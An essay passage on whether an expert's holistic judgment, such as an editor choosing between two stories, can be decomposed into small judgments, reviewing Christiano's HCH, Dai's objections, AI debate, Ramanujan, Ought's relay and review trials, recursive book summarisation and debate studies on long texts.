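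The method can also be slow, because there are about 1.8 billion ways to keep cutting a 20-word sentence in two until only single words remain. But the sentence contains only 210 stretches of consecutive words, so a system that stores its answers for each stretch could avoid most of the repetition. Stretches with several possible meanings would add more work.

Correcting mistakes is harder. A translator who reads a finished sentence can often tell that something is wrong and then look for the cause. Dai points out that nobody in the scheme can do this, because nobody reads the finished sentence. Customers could complain about bad translations, but the system would still have to find which of a huge number of small answers was responsible.

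### From a picture to a single pixel

Christiano was more optimistic about recognising images. Saunders quotes his description of a game, inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and defends this with a simpler claim, for example that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle roughly separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is then allowed to look at.

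After three rounds of the game, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. OpenAI describes a related version in which the debaters take turns revealing single pixels of an image to a judge who sees nothing else. The full image stands for more information than a person can take in, and each pixel stands for one point in a spoken debate.

Suppose a picture has a million pixels and every claim about it rests on ten simpler ones. A dishonest debater who denies that the picture shows a cat has to reject at least one of the ten claims that support it, then one of the ten below that, and so on. After six steps, the debaters are arguing about one pixel. Without debaters to point out where they disagree, people would have to judge every claim from the pixels up to the cat, which takes 1,111,111 answers.

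The debaters can also see the whole picture, which nobody in a low-bandwidth scheme can do. An honest debater may recognize a cat at once and only then look for reasons, such as its ears. The game therefore shows that small claims can support a verdict once somebody has reached it. Christiano thought people could also reach the verdict by following the tree in reverse, but they would have to find the ears without seeing the whole animal.

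Some disputes about pictures can't be resolved by examining individual pixels. A light pixel may belong to a whisker or to a reflection on dark fur, and you can't tell which from its colour alone. Two people may agree about every pixel of a clumsy drawing and still disagree about whether it shows a cat or a dog.

The comments on Saunders's essay include a harder example, photographs of two people who look alike. People can reliably tell the faces apart by subtle differences in features or proportions, but can't explain from memory what those differences are. Those who described the robber in the verbal overshadowing experiments had a similar difficulty. But debaters with the photographs in front of them can measure things that witnesses never put into words. If one man's eyes are slightly further apart, a judge can check that pixel by pixel. As with the beads on the chicks, someone would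 first have to discover which measurement matters.

### Comparing two stories that nobody has read

A magazine could choose between two stories by recursive comparison, which splits the comparison into smaller ones and combines the results. Suppose both stories are about a necromancer, each is 540 words long and has three scenes, and an editor who has read both prefers story B.

| | Story A, told excitedly | Story B, told in an even tone | Better scene on its own |
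|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | He haggles with a widow | He mends a fence | A |
| Scene 2 | He raises her husband | He raises a dead dog | A |
| Scene 3 | The husband escapes | He raises his daughter | B |

The simplest method is to compare the scenes in pairs and count the winners. Story A wins two to one, but the editor prefers B because the narrator describes his daughter exactly as he described the fence, which is chilling only to someone who remembers the fence. B's dull first scene loses its own comparison but helps the story as a whole.

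Passing up descriptions works better than passing up winners. Suppose each judge can read only 38 words. Twenty-seven judges each read a 20-word piece of story B and write a note of up to ten words about its tone and events. Nine more each combine three notes into one, three more combine those nine notes into one per scene, and another combines the three scene notes. The resulting note, which takes 40 short answers to produce, might read "Even tone, from fence-mending to raising his dead daughter". Another 40 answers produce a note on story A. A final judge compares the two notes and may well choose B, as the editor did.

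The method depends on keeping tone and events together, for the same reason that scoring diction and subject separately failed in the earlier example. It also depends on what people leave out. Saunders estimates that a 540-word story contains about 1,400 bits and a ten-word note about 27, so the final judge receives around 2% of the information. This may be enough if the note contains what matters. But the people who shorten the notes have to decide what matters before anybody knows how the scenes fit together, so whoever summarises the first scene could reasonably leave out the fence.

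Now suppose nobody asks about tone. The notes record only events, and the final judge learns that story A has a bargain, a resurrection and an escape, while story B has a fence, a dog and a daughter. The judge picks A. Every answer was correct, so rechecking them would not reveal the mistake.

An editor reading story B notices the calm tone by the third scene and starts to wonder about it without being asked. In the recursive scheme, somebody has to choose the questions without having had this experience. It may help to ask every reader whether anything in their piece seems odd. That would catch a strange word, but it would miss the calm, because twenty calm words about mending a fence aren't odd on their own. Similarly, Dai argues that people with a shallow understanding of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so they don't ask which meaning is intended.

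Saunders replies to Dai that the limit applies only while the overseers are at work. Before that, people can spend as long as they like preparing them, for example by writing a manual with a checklist of ways in which small questions can mislead. For the magazine, editors who have read thousands of whole stories could write "always ask about tone" in the manual. Dai doubts that this would preserve the overseers' own skill. He argues that if they can't use their native understanding, training them amounts to giving them an algorithm to carry out by hand.

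The magazine could improve its manual by running the scheme on old submissions and studying the cases where the scheme and the editor disagreed. Spangher and colleagues searched for missing criteria in much the same way. The method should find common omissions such as tone, but it will not find a question that first matters in a future story.

Christiano's measure of complexity shows why such questions are difficult for the scheme. He counts a question as simple if people are likely to come up with it. To estimate this likelihood, he imagines that half the time, someone picks a random question and then one of its subquestions. If each question has 16 subquestions, a question leads to any given one of them with probability ½ × 1/16, or 1/32. Ignoring other ways of arriving at it, the subquestion is simpler than the original only if it could have come from more than 32 equally likely questions,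 which means it must leave out more than five bits of information about where it came from.

"Is the tone even?" passes this test easily because it could be asked about almost any story. "Does his calm about the fence make his calm about his daughter worse?" is useful for only one story. A judge could ask the more general "Does {passage 1} change the effect of {passage 2}?", but someone would have to read enough of both passages to answer it. If Sibley is right that aesthetic qualities depend on the exact combination of features, the questions that decide between good stories will often be this specific.

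### Whether a decomposition exists, what it costs and who could find it

People who say that intuition can or can't be decomposed may be making any of several claims. The weakest is that some decomposition exists, and this is almost always true. A logic gate with two inputs takes two bits and returns one. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. Gates of this kind are enough to build any function with a finite number of inputs:

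1. List every possible input together with the right answer.
2. For each input whose answer is 1, build a chain of gates that returns 1 for that input and no other.
3. Join the chains with OR gates, so that the circuit returns 1 if any chain does.

There are finitely many stories of up to 540 words. If an editor's verdict depends only on the text and stays the same from day to day, some circuit of two-input gates can reproduce it exactly, and each gate could be a person who sees two bits. But to build it this way, someone would already need the editor's verdict on every possible story.

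A stronger claim is that the decomposition is affordable. For most functions it isn't, and a counting argument shows why. With *n* input bits there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and each could have the answer 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different functions. A circuit of *s* gates has far fewer variations. Each gate performs one of 16 operations on two signals, which come from the inputs or from other gates. Ignoring circuits that differ only in how the gates are numbered, this gives roughly *s* to the power *s* possibilities, or about *s* log₂ *s* bits of choice. To have a circuit for every function, *s* log₂ *s* has to be at least about 2ⁿ, which requires about

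*s* ≈ 2ⁿ / *n*

gates. Most functions of 20 yes-or-no features therefore need about 52,000 gates. For most functions of 1,400 bits, the length of one of the necromancer stories, the number of gates has more than 400 digits.

An editor's taste can't be one of the functions that require an impractical amount of computation, because a human brain computes it in a few minutes with about 86 billion neurons. Some functions need only a single gate, such as checking whether diction suits subject. So a practical decomposition of the editor's verdict probably exists, though the only one we can be confident of is a simulation of the editor's brain.

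The computation required has also been a problem for debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the original framework assumed the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. A debate that looks short to the judge may therefore require an enormous amount of work from the debaters.

The strongest claim is that people can find the decomposition. They can fail to find it even when the circuit is tiny. Christiano's example is a random circuit of 20 gates. An observer can choose the inputs and see the outputs but can't look inside, and at some point can only guess and check. With ten input bits, there are more than 10⁴⁰ ways to wire such a circuit, so working out the wiring may be hopeless even though running the circuit takes very little computation.

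Neural networks show how much these claims can differ. A network consists of small operations, mostly multiplications and additions, each of which anyone could do with a pencil. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that learned readers' preferences in the study by Spangher and colleagues, has about 8 billion weights. Processing one word takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a person doing one operation a second would need about 500 years for each word. In principle, a large enough crowd could rank stories this way, with each person answering questions such as "what is 0.13 times 2.4?".

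None of these people would need any taste, because the knowledge is in the network's weights. Training set those weights by showing the network many whole texts along with readers' reactions. The crowd would be rebuilding a judgment from small explicit steps, but only by using weights already learned from whole texts.

Dai could see only one way for low-bandwidth overseers to match the best machine translators, which was to imitate the translation network step by step. The overseers would then be "human transistors", and their own knowledge of the language would go unused. He asked why anyone would not simply run the algorithm on a computer. Christiano answered that people can do more with a small input than hand-written code can, and that his method might turn an algorithm that works but is impossibly slow into a competitive one. He also expected the overseers to find a different way of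 translating that used what they know.

One commenter on Saunders's essay, who is unusually fond of explicit reasoning, guesses that such reasoning can outperform intuition on many types of problem if given a very large budget. But the commenter came to think that the tasks would be "absolutely tiny" and would need huge amounts of structure to hold them together. For a story, that structure would have to include a way to discover that the fence matters.

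### Ramanujan's flashes of insight

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a standard test case for these ideas because he couldn't explain how he had found some of his results. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (Zhu, 2019) retells a famous example. On a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, the numbers before house *x* have the same total as the numbers after it. The task is to find *n* and *x*, given that *n* is between 50 and 500.

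Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of problems. Asked how he had done it, he said that when he heard the problem he knew the answer was a continued fraction, so he asked himself which one, and the answer came to his mind.

The puzzle itself doesn't require a genius. The two totals are equal when

*x*² = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

so people could take every *n* from 50 to 500, calculate the right-hand side and see whether it is a square. After at most 451 easy questions, they would find that *n* is 288 and *x* is 204. Anyone can check this, since the numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers from 205 to 288.

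Ramanujan's answer covers streets of every length. Multiplying the equation by 8 and rearranging it gives

(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1

This means that (2*n* + 1)/(2*x*) is very close to the square root of 2, which can be written as a continued fraction:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Cutting the fraction off after more and more steps gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second value, starting with 3/2, gives a solution. For 577/408, 2*n* + 1 = 577 and 2*x* = 408, so the house is number 204 on a street of 288. Each step of this explanation is short, but the steps don't show how somebody who had just heard the puzzle would think of continued fractions.

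Zhu draws the same distinction between checking and finding. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct. Zhu accepts that explicit verbal reasoning is enough to check such results but sees no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. As far as Zhu knows, no mathematician since Ramanujan has reasoned in his style.

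This matters for HCH because Christiano wants it to be better informed than any simpler computation, including an AI that reaches its conclusions in ways people don't understand. He asks whether this is possible in *Towards formalizing universality*. Suppose HCH gives a conjecture a 70% chance of being true, while an AI theorem prover gives it 90%. If HCH is better informed, someone who learns both numbers should stay with 70%, because HCH has already taken account of whatever led the prover to 90%. If the prover reaches its results through flashes of insight, as Ramanujan did, HCH would have to know everything those insights reveal.

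Replying to Zhu, Dai guesses that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover, find out why its methods work and then reason in the same way. He finds this plausible but doubts it would be quick. Christiano hopes HCH will need only a fixed multiple of the resources used by the computation it has to match. Dai argues that the effort needed to understand a convoluted algorithm could grow much faster than the computation needed to run it, and that people might first have to develop new theories. With a multiple of ten, matching a prover that takes a million steps would take ten million steps of human reasoning. If the reasoning required grew with the square of the prover's steps, it would take a trillion.

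Another reply to Zhu suggests a weaker goal, at least for one of Christiano's applications. HCH could mark as problematic any computation it can't understand within its budget, and accept only the rest. This would be safer, but it would reject some of Ramanujan's best ideas. A magazine with the same policy would reject every story whose merits nobody could explain.

Christiano worries most about computations that "just work", meaning they have a good record but no intelligible argument behind them. He is more hopeful when a computation follows rules of deduction or a model of how things behave, because HCH can test the rules or model against past observations and then follow the reasoning. From the outside, an editor's taste often looks like a computation that just works. Someone could learn to trust the editor's verdicts by studying the editor's record, but would still need the editor to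 judge the next story.

In *Intuition*, Harth denies that flashes of insight are a special kind of thinking. People catch a ball without knowing how their brains predict where it will land, and they know that 8 × 5 is 40 without noticing any calculation. Harth thinks people speak of intuition only when they can't explain a result afterwards. If someone feels that a conjecture is true and then finds a proof, they cite the proof, although it wasn't what first convinced them.

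Harth uses the term "primitives" for mental steps that a person performs but can't look inside. Most adults have a primitive for 8 × 5. Professional chess players have primitives for judging how promising a position is, and Ramanujan had very complicated ones for certain problems. People acquire primitives through experience and talent, often over thousands of hours. The people in HCH don't have that long to learn, and they can't split a primitive into parts that its owner has never seen. Harth concludes that HCH can begin with an expert but can't add much to the expert's primitives.

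This is why nobody would build HCH from copies of a person who had never read fiction. But using an experienced editor doesn't solve the problem if the editor may see only 38 words at a time. Many of the editor's primitives presumably respond to a scene or a whole story, so the editor would never use them.

Harth's argument also leaves open whether someone else could replace a primitive with a different method. A child who can't recall 8 × 5 can add five eights. Novices with a page of drawings could sort many pictures of chicks without the professionals' memory for types. In both cases, simpler steps gave the same answers, though they were probably not the steps the expert's brain took. Simpler steps might also replace an editor's sense that an ending works, but somebody would have to find them.

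Mathematics suits part judgments because a proof can make up for missing insight. Each line of a detailed proof follows from a few earlier lines, so a person who sees only those lines can check it, and nobody has to know how Ramanujan thought of the result. If HCH can search through enough candidate proofs, it may find results that none of its people would have guessed. A search through candidate stories would need some way to recognise the good ones, and checking the parts of a story separately can't show that the whole is good. Science is closer to mathematics, since an experiment can eventually show that a strange idea was right, but somebody first has to think the idea is worth testing.

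## Trials in which no judge saw the whole

Mathematics looks like a good place to try dividing up thought, since people can check a proof line by line. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a trial that Ought, a non-profit that studied how to split thinking into small pieces, ran with 103 volunteer programmers in autumn 2018. The puzzles needed both a mathematical idea and a working program. A simple one was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In the relay, each player had ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them.

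The players solved four of the 40 puzzles they started. In the longest relay, a mistake in one line of code survived until the last of 41 players, because ten minutes was too little time to find it. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* similarly warns that failures may go unnoticed when nobody sees the big picture.

Players could read everything, but they often ran out of time. One recalled opening a ten-page document and needing the full ten minutes to read it. The same player made the most progress when the notes named a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

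Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. The 48 hours of work averaged 72 minutes per puzzle, which means many relays stopped before someone working alone would have finished.

### Judging a review from quotations

By 2019, Ought had switched from having people divide a task to having them divide the evaluation of an answer. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes trials in which a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words. Two experts had read the entire review. One answered honestly, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, but each one started a new contest in which a different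 judge had to work out which expert's reply was honest. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

These contests grew too large to manage. One ran for more than two months and involved 22 people and 42 subquestions without reaching a verdict. Ought had also expected players to discover good ways of questioning the experts, but many of the players' strategies worked only for album reviews or under the rules of this game. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown the method to be reliable.

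For its next trial, Ought (2020) used small arguments with a fixed structure. An expert read a film review by the American critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert was at least 90% sure that the claim was true or that it was false, and argued for it either way, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge then saw one step of the argument. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely.

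| What the judges saw between them | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method rejected nearly all of the false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. These results overstate how well it worked, because Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' answers after seeing which ones gave good results. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the choice of rules mattered a lot. Under another reasonable rule, accuracy with subclaims fell to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

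Some of the mistakes were careless, but others came from the division itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature people in their twenties. A reader of the whole review could tell, partly because one of them had finished college, but no short quotation settled the matter. Experts also couldn't use a quotation to show that the review never expressed a certain opinion.

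Ought found the opposite problem in reviews that praise a film indirectly. One paragraph lists the unpleasant encounters that finally make a decent woman snap. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. A critic may also spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Judges who saw only a few quotations missed the overall effect, which is also what an editor responds to in a story.

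Ought expected larger arguments to capture more nuance and hoped that the method would eventually work for whole collections of books. The trial gives little support for this, since adding subclaims raised accuracy from 65% to 69%, too small a difference to show that they helped.

### Novels summarised in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, divided up texts that were hundreds of times longer. Their team at OpenAI, which included Christiano, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels that it could not read in one go. The method works as follows:

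1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words each.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most about a hundred words.
3. It joins 10 to 13 of these summaries and summarises the result.
4. It repeats this with the new summaries until only one is left, usually after two more rounds.

At each step, the model's input also includes as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as will fit, to give a rough account of what has happened so far.

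People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two of the model's. They compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. This made the training practical, because reading a book took a person over 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, together more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. But if a passage's summary was wrong, the people judging the next level could not tell.

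Wu and colleagues tested the final summaries on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two people read each book in full, wrote a summary, and then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, and some human summaries scored no higher. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They also scored lower than its work on any of the smaller tasks, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next.

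Many of the summaries contained the important events but read like a list. The best-rated machine summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* begins with him winning the presidency. The best human summary follows him from his school days in Hawaii through his marriage and his time in the Senate, and mentions the strain politics put on his family.

Other errors came from missing context. When a man in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand, the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe two losses that more careful work on each passage would not prevent. A detail early in a mystery may look trivial until the ending explains it. An author may also build love or resentment through many small remarks that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together form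 one of the book's main themes. The fence in the necromancer story could be lost in the same way.

The human summaries were also short, so compression alone can't explain the difference. A person who has finished the book knows how it ends when deciding what to leave out, while the model had to decide passage by passage.

Part of the gap may be due to how weak GPT-3 was. Wu and colleagues could not give the same model a whole novel for comparison, because it could process only about 1,500 words at a time. They thought more training at the top level might in theory make the summaries more coherent, but they found such training difficult, and their last model was worse than the one before it. They also suggested letting the model learn how to divide a book, since their program always divided it the same way.

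In late 2025, Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed recursive language models, in which a model writes code to search a long text and sends selected passages to further copies of itself. The model can return to the original text when an answer looks doubtful, which Wu and colleagues' model could not do. The method handled texts far too long for the model to read at once, but the tests mostly involved finding, counting or combining facts, so they don't show whether it would detect a theme spread thinly over a novel. Dividing the work can also lead to worse results when people rely on the model that divides it, as happened in the trial by Shi and colleagues on questions that the AI had got wrong.

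### Debates about stories the judge has not read

In debate, by contrast, the debaters read the whole text and only the judge does not. Several teams have tested debate with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them short stories. The question writers had read the passages in full and tried to write questions that would be hard for anyone who only skimmed.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges a written argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and neither did a second round of counterarguments. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had judges question two human debaters, who could quote from a story the judges had not read in full. These judges chose the right answer more often than judges who questioned a single adviser arguing for one answer, which might be wrong. In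 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Both human judges and weaker models were again more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, and the judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive.

The results differ partly because the later debates gave judges more information. Judges in the early trials received finished arguments and couldn't ask about a weak point. In the later trials, the debaters answered each other over several rounds, and software marked which quotations really came from the story. The comparisons also differed. Parrish and colleagues tested whether judges do better with arguments than without them, while Michael and colleagues tested whether judges do better with two opposing experts than with one who may be misleading. Debate could be better than a single expert and still no better than having no arguments, although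 Khan and colleagues found that it also did better than giving the judge no help.

All of these questions have an agreed answer that careful readers can find in the text. If the question is why a character lied, an honest debater can usually quote a line that the other side has trouble explaining away. A debater who thinks story B is better than story A may have no such line. They could quote the passages about the fence and the daughter and explain why the narrator's calm is chilling, but the judge would have to imagine an effect that depends on reading everything between those passages. The opponent could quote the story just as accurately to argue that it is dull.

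### Whether people can divide hard problems

The AI researcher John Wentworth thinks nobody should have been surprised by the relay. In a deliberately one-sided essay in 2022, he argued that people are bad at dividing intellectual work and that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows it. His example is a contract drawn up by a business owner, who knows what the business needs, and a lawyer, who knows the law. An owner who also knew the law would usually write a better one alone. He says businesses have had good reason to solve this problem for centuries and still have no general solution.

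An engineer who agreed with him described designing complicated devices in teams of ten. The members had to explain things to one another constantly, until they all understood much of the whole project, because the best fix for a laser problem might be to change the software. The engineer thought a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would have failed completely.

Wei Dai, although sceptical of HCH himself, replied that companies are a poor comparison. Employees have different interests and try to take credit for success, whereas the copies in HCH all want the same thing and can be added freely. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who largely shared a goal. Another participant supported Wentworth with an example from his own shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely but still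 spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do, because none of them knew how much a given restriction burdened the others.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, had predicted before the relay began that ten minutes would be too short for a hard puzzle, but he was more hopeful about 30 minutes. He also pointed out that copies of one AI system could work out an elaborate method of cooperation once and all use it, while a company has to train every employee separately. Wentworth agreed, but said that if so much depends on such a method, researchers should prioritize testing one on people now.

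Others objected that large companies obviously achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as assembly lines show. But he claims that a hard problem may contain one part that people can't divide without missing something crucial, and that one such part is enough to make the whole approach fail.

Companies' experience is fairly strong evidence against schemes that give each person ten minutes or a few dozen words, since employees see far more than that and still struggle. It is weaker evidence about evaluation, because companies mostly divide the work of making things, and an editor's readers don't have to write the story. Still, choosing between two good stories could easily involve noticing how one passage changes the effect of another, which is the kind of task Wentworth has in mind.

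### The missing experiment

None of these trials tested whether judges who see only parts of several works can rank them as experts do. Ought's judges had to work out what a critic thought, the questions in the debates had agreed answers, and Wu and colleagues' readers rated the summaries, not the novels.

A magazine could run such a test with a few dozen submissions. Several editors would first read every story in full, compare the stories in pairs, and later repeat some comparisons to show how stable their ranking is. Other people would then each read a single passage and write a short note about it. A third group would combine the notes, and final judges who had seen only the combined notes would compare the stories. The editors must not write the questions with these stories in mind, because their own reading of the whole would then influence the scheme.

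The result would mean little without two comparison groups drawn from the same people as the passage readers. One would read the stories whole, and the other would read only the first page of each. Suppose the rankings correlate with the editors' at 0.6 for people who read whole stories, 0.4 for the judges with notes, and 0.35 for people who read one page. Dividing the stories would then have lowered the correlation by 0.2, and the notes would have raised it only 0.05 above that of the one-page readers. If the judges with notes reached 0.58, the notes would have preserved nearly everything that ordinary readers get from a whole story, and the remaining gap would come from the editors' greater skill.

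The same design would work for research ideas, with one person reading only the question, another only the method and a third only the budget. The 43 ideas from the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang would make a good first set, because a trial could test whether the judges with notes predict the ratings given after the work was done better than the experts who had read each proposal in full.
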